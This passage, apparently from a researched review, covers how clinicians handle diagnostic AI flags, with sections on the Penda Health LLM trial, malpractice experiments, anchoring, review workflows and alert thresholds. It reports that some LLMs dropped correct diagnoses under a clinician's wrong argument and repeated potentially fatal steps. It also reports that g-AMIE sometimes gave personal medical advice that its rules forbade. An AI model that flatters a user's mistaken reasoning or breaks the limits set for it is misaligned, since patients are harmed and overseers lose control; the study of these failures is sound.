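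In the screening example, about 8% of flagged patients had the disease. That is too low to justify a treatment with a threshold of 10%, but high enough to justify a harmless test. If the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a positive result raises the probability from 8% to about 61%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1%. The doctor can then treat the patients who test positive and reassure the others.

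The rule also covers actions other than treatment. For the woman with an eGFR of 52, repeating the blood test and checking her urine for protein require hardly any evidence. Recording a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease requires more, because later doctors will treat it as established. A kidney biopsy can cause bleeding, so clinicians need a strong reason to think the result would change her treatment.

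Waiting can also do harm, though it does little to the woman with the low eGFR, whose diagnosis requires three months of results anyway. A patient with suspected sepsis could die without prompt treatment, so doctors start antibiotics on much weaker evidence. A confidence score of 30% could therefore justify antibiotics for one patient but not a biopsy for another.

### Whether a flag leads to a test

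When software detects signs of low ejection fraction on an electrocardiogram, the next step is an echocardiogram, which is safe and painless and largely settles the question. The EAGLE trial (Yao and colleagues, 2021) compared primary care teams that saw the software's results with teams that did not, across 120 teams in the American Midwest. Among patients with a positive result, only 49.6% had an echocardiogram when the team saw the result, compared with 38.1% when it did not. Doctors diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of all patients in the group with the software and 1.6% in the other group.

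The software helped, but half of the patients it flagged still did not have the scan. Some may have declined it, or been so ill with something else that the result wouldn't have mattered. In the later Taiwanese trial, alerts did not raise the share of flagged patients who had a scan, perhaps because those patients were in hospital, where doctors order many echocardiograms anyway.

### The Penda Health trial

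The software that alerted Njeri replaced the LLM that Penda's clinicians had to call up with a button. The new version runs automatically each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026).

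Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two worked with the LLM and 51 used the same record system without it. The researchers telephoned the 9,347 patients in the analysis 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

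Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the LLM, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others and the two groups are unevenly spread among them. They were very uneven here. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the LLM group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

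| | Failures with LLM | Failures without LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The failure rate is 20% lower with the LLM at each clinic, but slightly higher overall because most of the LLM group attended Clinic A, where treatment fails three times as often.

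The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, since it accounts for these differences. But when adjustment reverses a result, the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model. Each clinician was in only one group, so the model can't compare the same person with and without the LLM. The paper reports that the estimates favoured the LLM at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

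The model's estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. Co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the LLM group had slightly more failures.

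The panel attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the LLM. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. The LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the LLM group. The saving covers the cost of running the model but may not cover building and supporting the whole system.

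The trial also tracked whether some diagnoses led to tests or treatment. Clinicians with the LLM tested only 74 of the 1,447 patients they had classified as at risk of diabetes (5.1%), and those without it tested 92 of 1,578 (5.8%). Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the LLM group and 24% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians can be right to take more readings before prescribing, but a better diagnosis will do little for patients if so few go on to have tests or treatment.

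### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

That last figure sounds alarming, so it matters what "justified" meant. The physicians were judging whether the clinician had good clinical reasons for following the advice or not following it, and the paper gives no criteria for this. The counts in its flow diagram show how they seem to have applied the word:

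| What the clinician did | Alerts | Advice at least mostly safe | Decision judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 532 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 206 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 284 |

The panel approved of nearly every decision to follow the advice fully and very few of the others. Of the 716 decisions it called unjustified, 701 followed the advice only partly or not at all.

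This is a strict standard. A clinician might take a missing temperature, as advised, but skip a blood test that the patient can't afford, and the record might not say why. The whole LLM group had only 102 treatment failures, so most of the 716 unjustified decisions can't have led to one. But even if a quarter of those decisions were real mistakes, clinicians would have failed to follow good advice in nearly one alert in five.

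The same diagram shows that clinicians were only a little more wary of bad advice than of good. They followed at least part of the advice in 712 of the 918 alerts where it was at least mostly safe (78%), and in 25 of the 42 where it was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate (60%). The 60% is rough because it rests on only 42 alerts, though Agweyu and colleagues found a similar share for the older version.

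### Why better notes need not mean better outcomes

An earlier study of almost the same software looked more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, after Penda gave the LLM to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the LLM. Clinicians with the LLM made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the software uses, paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

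The randomised trial's results for the notes were similar to this study's. Its panel was more likely to approve of the diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) when the clinician had the LLM. The two studies' results for patients were also similar. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the LLM group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better about a week later. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the question.

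Part of the explanation is that most patients at these clinics recover whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the LLM and 57% without it. Yet only about 4% of patients felt no better, so most of these errors can't have made a lasting difference to how patients felt. If clinicians' errors caused half of the treatment failures in the randomised trial, or 10 per 1,000 patients, and the LLM prevented 13% of those, there would be about one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. A trial of this size has almost no chance of detecting that difference.

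Physicians who rate notes can judge only what the clinician wrote down. If a clinician examines a child's abdomen but doesn't record it, the visit looks worse than it was. When the LLM prompts the clinician to add the missing detail, the rating improves even though the care is the same. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the LLM and 490 without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. An LLM had already assessed the same notes during the visit, and clinicians had edited them in response.

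Patients' behaviour can also make good care look worse than it is. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A parent who expected an antibiotic for a child's cold and didn't get one may well go elsewhere. If the parent instead brings the child back still coughing, the visit could count as a treatment failure in the trial.

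The two studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the advice. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the LLM left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the LLM, shared examples of alerts that had improved care, and showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. Their figure fell to 20%. The randomised trial added no incentives. Its control group may also have improved, since many of Penda's clinicians had used some version of the LLM before the trial and may have kept habits they learned from it.

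Averages can also hide a few visits where an alert matters a lot. Penda reviewed the deaths of two patients during the 2025 study, and the reviewers considered both potentially preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The LLM was running silently and had raised several red alerts, but the clinician did not have access to it. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level. The LLM recommended giving oxygen, but it isn't clear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which Penda had not yet made reliably visible. If most of the benefit comes from cases like these, a trial of 9,000 patients could easily miss it.

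Researchers can avoid the problem with notes by having a doctor examine the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics in which health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic saw and treated the same patients and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. The independent examination and the tests are useful because neither the changes nor the satisfaction shows that the new prescriptions were better.

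### What cardiologists say they do when AI disagrees

Many of the experiments on over-reliance forced doctors to accept or reject a suggestion, but in practice doctors can also order another test. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if AI contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The most common answer was to order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or review the patient's records, and only a few would do nothing.

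The cardiologists also said how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% if they had found disease and the AI had not, and 65% if the AI had found disease and they had not. The 65% is surprisingly low, because a cardiologist who is 65% sure that a patient does not have coronary disease presumably thinks there is a 35% chance that the patient does, which is far more than enough to justify a safe test. Perhaps they didn't mean "confidence" as a probability.

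Cardiologists who trusted AI more wanted to be more confident in their own judgment before ignoring it. The confidence they required rose by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, but this relationship was clear only when the cardiologist had found disease and the AI had not.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and doctors may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The same paper gives some idea of how often software and doctors disagree. In a trial of EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary disease in ultrasound scans of the heart under stress, the software and the cardiologist both reached a conclusion for 625 patients and disagreed about 113 of them (18%). Only the cardiologist found disease in 77 of these cases, and only the software did in the other 36. The software also rejected 222 of the 854 scans because of poor image quality,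 whereas cardiologists found 10 inconclusive.

If cardiologists order another test whenever they disagree with the software, they may avoid following bad advice but create a lot of extra work. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in false positives across the 61,000 stress scans done in the UK each year would lead to 610 unnecessary investigations, costing about £1.4 million. But some of the extra tests would find disease that the cardiologist had missed. Several of the cardiologists also worried about legal liability, which gives them another reason to order a test they don't think the patient needs.

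### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent. A team led by researchers at Brown University tested how AI affects such verdicts, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan and was being sued. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for a missed brain bleed:

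| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so participants were reacting to what the AI had found.

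Their reaction has some logic. If software could find the bleed, it was probably visible, and the radiologist had also dismissed a warning about it. But a jury hears only about a flag that turned out to be right. In the screening example, none of the 990 correct rejections would reach a court, so jurors may think the doctor ignored a reliable warning, even though most of the tool's warnings were false.

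Telling participants the software's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist, both when the AI had found the abnormality and when it had missed it. Michael Bernstein, one of the lead researchers, thinks that people tend to assume AI is always right and have more sympathy for a radiologist once they learn that it isn't. When the AI had also missed the bleed, participants may simply have reasoned that if its negative results are rarely wrong, the bleed was probably hard to see.

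The same researchers then tested whether looking at a scan twice affects how much a radiologist is blamed. They gave 282 people a similar case of a missed brain bleed, in which the radiologist had looked at the scan either once or twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. The experiment measured blame, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that a second look would find more bleeds. A second look would also take more time, and Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find that time.

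Similar experiments have covered treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after receiving either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

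Among 1,202 American adults, the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. The unusual dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's support therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points for either dose. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found much the same pattern among 2,000 Americans. In Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, 248 physicians also rated a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice lower than one who followed it (5.31 against 6.03).

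If these experiments are a good guide, the threat of a lawsuit is more likely to discourage doctors from disagreeing with AI than from using it. Lawyers had worried that it would discourage use. The effect on real verdicts could be smaller, because participants in such experiments read a short description and answer alone, whereas a real jury hears opposing lawyers and experts and then deliberates. There are few court decisions on AI in medicine to compare the results with.

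Fear of a lawsuit can be enough to change how a doctor practises. A radiologist who worries that a rejected flag could end up in court may order another scan for every flag, including those that are plainly wrong. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Ordering a scan for every flag also defeats the purpose of having a radiologist review them.

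### Who should be liable

Doctors know that they are usually the ones patients sue. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

The best argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they are the last people who can prevent harm. They can examine the patient, ask another question or order a test, and they may know something that isn't in the record. If the law protected doctors whenever they followed software, they would have less reason to check it. Patients would also lose the defendant who is easiest to identify, and might have to prove a fault in a model that even its makers can't fully explain. Developers can also argue that they don't control how a clinic uses their product.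 The Singapore clinic, for example, lowered the threshold at which its X-ray program flags an image as abnormal.

One argument for shifting liability to developers is that a doctor with a few minutes per patient can't test a model for hidden bias, and often didn't choose the software. Developers have the test results and can correct an error for every hospital at once. Having to pay for harm would also give them a financial reason to look for errors before a patient suffers. Even so, people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim.

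A sensible division of liability would depend on the kind of error. If software misses a tumour because its developer never tested it on a common type of scanner, the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily than the doctor. If the software correctly flags a tumour and the doctor never opens the alert, the doctor could have prevented the harm much more easily, unless the hospital sent the alert to the wrong person. Many cases will fall in between. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, points out that when nobody can see how a model reached its result, it is hard to tell whether the doctor relied on it unreasonably or the developer failed to test it properly.

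In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Without that insurance, protecting clinicians from liability would leave some harmed patients with nobody who could pay them.

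As Bettelheim describes it, the shield would cover harm caused by an AI product. It would not obviously help the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The disclosure rule might help more, because it would give the defence an error rate to show the jury.

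## How the review can be organised

A hospital that installs diagnostic software has to decide who reviews the suggestions, whether reviewers see them before or after forming their own opinion, how many to show and what to record. These choices can matter as much as the software's accuracy. Researchers have compared alternatives for only a few of them, including whether the clinician's diagnosis or the AI's comes first.

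### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may not think of other diagnoses, and an LLM may repeat the clinician's diagnosis if it is shown that diagnosis first.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as UpToDate and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the software could also compare the two sets of diagnoses and criticise each one.

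| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.) The 75% baseline comes from the second group's answers before they saw the AI's.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference could also be due to chance.

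This is some evidence for letting the AI go first. But as in the radiologists' experiment, the AI did well on its own, so the higher scores may only mean that doctors followed it more closely. The trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Letting the doctor go first also provides a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. With that record, Everett and colleagues could tell that the AI improved doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, a comparison that isn't possible for the doctors who saw the AI's answer first.

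The AI also showed anchoring, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. A doctor who sees the AI agree may take this as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own diagnoses.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's reasoning affects a model's diagnosis, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage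 points, while the mistaken clinician's reasoning lowered it by 5.4. Some of the gain must come from copying, because the expert's list of diagnoses always included the correct one.

The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that reviewers thought could lead to death. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

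Arguing with the model doesn't reliably reveal who is right. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted a correct argument in just 26% to 28% of cases.

Lopez and colleagues found that adding a sentence saying that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy GPT-5 had lost to misleading reasoning, and kept the benefit of the expert's reasoning. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that they repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it kept only 73% of the expert's helpful steps. The repeated runs take no extra time from the clinician, but they multiply the computing required.

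A simpler way to avoid anchoring in either direction is for the doctor and the software to assess the patient independently. The doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's, and the software reads only the patient's data. This might take the doctor an extra minute per patient. Everett and colleagues didn't test this approach, because the AI in their doctor-first group received the doctor's answers along with the case. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) recommends independent second readings in breast imaging for a related reason. It describes a radiologist who finds a suspicious lesion where the AI has also marked one, stops looking, and misses a second abnormality in the other breast.

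Software can also make suggestions while the clinician is writing, so neither opinion is independent. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested a program that suggests the next few words of a report when its confidence exceeds 0.5. Three radiologists each reported 50 X-rays with and without the program, and accepted 59% of its suggestions. Average writing time fell by 7.8%, though this could be chance, and one radiologist took longer with the program. The study used automatic measures to compare the reports with older ones, so it is weak evidence on whether the suggestions led to missed findings.

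### Five ways to arrange the review

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to the treating clinician | A disease nobody suspected, while the patient is still there | Correct flags that a busy clinician ignores | Minutes for every flag |
| Tool used on request | Alternatives in a case that feels difficult | Mistakes in a case that feels easy | Only when someone asks |
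| Separate team screens flags first | Correct flags that would get lost among false ones | Correct flags that the team rejects or passes on too late | Team's time for every flag, clinician's for those passed on |
| AI check after a human reading | Findings the reader overlooked | Findings that both overlooked | Review of every disagreement |
| Delayed sign-off of an AI consultation | Errors visible in the AI's notes | Symptoms the AI never asked about | Less than a full consultation |

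Alerts to the treating clinician suit diseases such as sepsis, where a delay of hours matters. This approach also has the most trial evidence, though the results are mixed. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with 19,580 patients, in which sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. It argues that hospitals should judge an alert system by whether it speeds up care without producing too many alerts or leading to unnecessary treatment.

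Sending the alert to a second person may help when the first is busy. In the emergency department trial that tested a flag and a message to a pharmacist together, patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

A tool that runs only when a doctor asks for it takes the least time, but doctors have to remember to use it. In one emergency department, they used one less and less as a shift went on. Such a tool makes more sense as an addition to alerts than as the only protection against missed diagnoses.

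A separate team can reduce the number of false flags that reach clinicians. The 10,000-patient example had 85 correct flags and 990 false ones. If nurses screen these first, pass on 90% of the correct flags and remove 90% of the false ones, clinicians receive about 176 flags, of which about 44% are correct instead of 8%. At three minutes per flag, clinicians' reviewing time falls from 54 hours to about nine. But the hospital also pays for the nurses' 54 hours, and the nurses wrongly remove the flags of eight or nine patients who have the disease.

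The loss may be worth it if clinicians would otherwise ignore most of the flags. In the trial of cancer triggers, someone checked the records before contacting the doctors, and patients had their diagnostic tests sooner than with usual care. The trial tested the whole process, so trial evidence for the screening step alone is still missing. Screening also adds a delay, which matters little for an abnormal stool test but a great deal for sepsis.

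### An AI check after the radiologist

A hospital can save reviewing time by having someone look only at cases where the software and the first reader disagree. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in 10,333 patients at Shengjing Hospital in Shenyang, China. They used LiON, a program that looks for liver tumours on CT scans.

*Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, Biotech Hunter's copy of a trial registration, describes one way to organise the review. Radiologists read the scans as usual without seeing the AI's results. The software read the same scans separately and had its results ready the next day. A dedicated senior radiologist then reviewed any disagreements between the radiologists and the software, and sent difficult ones to a panel of specialists. The hospital recorded every disagreement and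 its outcome.

The check found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, or one malignancy for every 689 patients. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to the specialist team. *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊* (赵, 2026) describes a 65-year-old with a history of bladder cancer whose liver tests and tumour markers were normal. The first radiologist had reported only a calcified spot in the liver. After the AI identified a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere, the radiologists changed the report and suggested chemotherapy.

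It is less clear how much the patients benefited. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) reports that the findings changed treatment plans for the 15 patients, while Caixin's *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026) reports that four changed treatment immediately. Zhang and colleagues mention changes in "a subset of patients". The trial had no comparison group, and later scans might have found some of the tumours anyway. Alibaba's research academy, which developed the software, took part in the study. The hospital has since registered a randomised trial that will count missed malignant tumours with and without AI, but Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT* lists it as not yet recruiting.

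The review time depends on how often the two disagree. If they had disagreed on 5% of scans and the senior radiologist had spent five minutes on each disputed scan, the trial would have required 43 hours of review, or nearly three hours per malignant tumour found. That would be a good use of time for most hospitals. If they had disagreed on 30%, the review would have taken about 17 hours per tumour.

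Nobody reviews a tumour that both readers miss, and software also often misses small tumours. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a different program working alone found 71.0% of the liver metastases from bowel cancer. It found 85.3% of those at least 10 mm across, but few of those under 5 mm.

The senior radiologist may also reject a correct flag because the lesion is invisible to them. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* describes 37 patients in whom software found malignant lesions before the clinical reports mentioned them. A radiologist looking at the scans unaided couldn't identify 12 of the 37. The researchers excluded another 163 flagged cases, so these figures don't show how often the software's flags were right. If a hospital settles every disagreement by looking at the same image again, it will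 probably miss such cases. A reviewer who isn't sure should be able to order a different scan or repeat the first one later.

A second radiologist can do the same job without AI, but every scan then has to be read twice. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* looked at 3,902 emergency scans for bleeding inside the skull. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist found 16 of them, or two-thirds. However, the three programs together had a better chance of finding a bleed than one would.

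Many countries already use two readers for breast screening, and AI can replace one of them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI was instead the first reader, and a radiologist saw its assessment before deciding. The final decision was right in 80.8% of cases, compared with 85.0% when a human read first.

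When the first opinion was wrong, the radiologists in that study had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. But the AI flagged too many healthy women at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and the radiologists couldn't make up for that.

### Signing off an AI consultation

In a more ambitious arrangement, the AI interviews the patient and a doctor reviews the result later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical-conversation LLM, AMIE. g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text but must not give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A separate component checks each message and rewrites any that break this rule. The software then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note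 with possible diagnoses and a plan. A doctor reads these beside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for another consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues used actors to play patients in 60 scenarios. g-AMIE's first diagnosis, before the reviewing physicians made any edits, was right in 81.7% of them. Early-career physicians who took histories under the same restrictions were right in 53.3%, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 63.3%. These clinicians don't normally work this way, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them.

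The physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Physicians approved the message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, but independent evaluators judged their decisions appropriate in only half. Edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. Some of the decline may be because physicians shortened the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses.

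A doctor who reviews a transcript also lacks the answers to any questions the software didn't ask. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important. Both groups of clinicians covered fewer, but a doctor in the room can still ask about the rest, whereas a reviewer has to notice the gap and contact the patient. In 10% of the consultations, g-AMIE gave personal medical advice before any physician had reviewed it.

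Trials of delayed sign-off with real patients are lacking. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic, but a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. No physician had to, though with 100 patients the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Live supervision is safer and makes sense for testing the software, but it can't save physicians time, because it occupies one for the whole conversation and these patients then saw another clinician as well.

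### Setting the alert threshold

Most diagnostic software produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more patients with the disease but also produces more false flags. The right balance depends on what clinicians will do when a patient is flagged.

Net benefit puts true and false flags on one scale. If *TP* is the number of true flags, *FP* the number of false ones, *N* the number of patients, and *p* the lowest probability of disease at which a clinician would act, then

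$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last fraction is the harm of a false flag divided by the benefit of a true one, as in Pauker and Kassirer's rule for when to treat. If clinicians would act once the probability of disease reaches 5%, the harm of a false flag is 1/19 of the benefit of a true one. If they would act only once it reaches 10%, the fraction is 1/9.

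In the 10,000-patient example, the net benefit at a 5% threshold is 0.0085 − 0.099 × 1/19, or about +0.0033, which is equivalent to finding 33 of the patients with the disease and raising no false flags. At a 10% threshold, it is 0.0085 − 0.099 × 1/9 = −0.0025, so acting on the flags is worse than not using the software. The same tool could therefore help if a flag leads to a safe blood test and do harm if it leads to a treatment with serious side effects.

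The break-even point is 7.9%, the positive predictive value. The lower limit is 0.17%, the chance that a patient without a flag has the disease (15 in 8,925). If an action is worthwhile even at that level, the hospital should offer it to everyone and doesn't need the software.

To choose a threshold, the hospital decides on *p* and then calculates the net benefit at several thresholds. Suppose a stricter setting lowers sensitivity from 85% to 60% but raises specificity from 90% to 98%. The software then raises 258 flags instead of 1,075, and 60 of the 258 are correct.

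| Lowest probability at which clinicians act | Net benefit, original threshold | Net benefit, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.0075 | +0.0058 |
| 5% | +0.0033 | +0.0050 |
| 10% | −0.0025 | +0.0038 |

The original threshold is better for an action that is worthwhile at 1%, and the stricter threshold is better for the other actions. The stricter threshold also cuts reviewing time, which the formula doesn't include, from 54 hours to 13.

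Published sepsis models differ even more than this. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites one with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, and another with a specificity of 64% and a sensitivity of 90%. If 10% of patients have sepsis and the models perform as reported, the second has the higher net benefit when clinicians' threshold for acting is a sepsis probability below about 17%. But it would flag 414 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44 for the first, and staff might stop responding.

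The net benefit formula assumes that every flagged patient gets the test or treatment. If clinicians review the flags first and dismiss most of the false ones, the hospital should count only the patients who go on to have the test or treatment. A tool with a negative net benefit on its own can then have a positive one, as long as the reviewers don't also dismiss too many of the correct flags.

### Urgent flags, rejections and flags nobody answers

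Software need not interrupt clinicians for every flag. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes software that checks finished radiology reports for errors, such as a conclusion that doesn't match the findings. It flagged 90 of 638 reports (14.1%) but rated only six as critical. At three minutes each, interruptions for all 90 would take four and a half hours, compared with 18 minutes for the six critical ones. Radiologists could check the others together at the end of the day.

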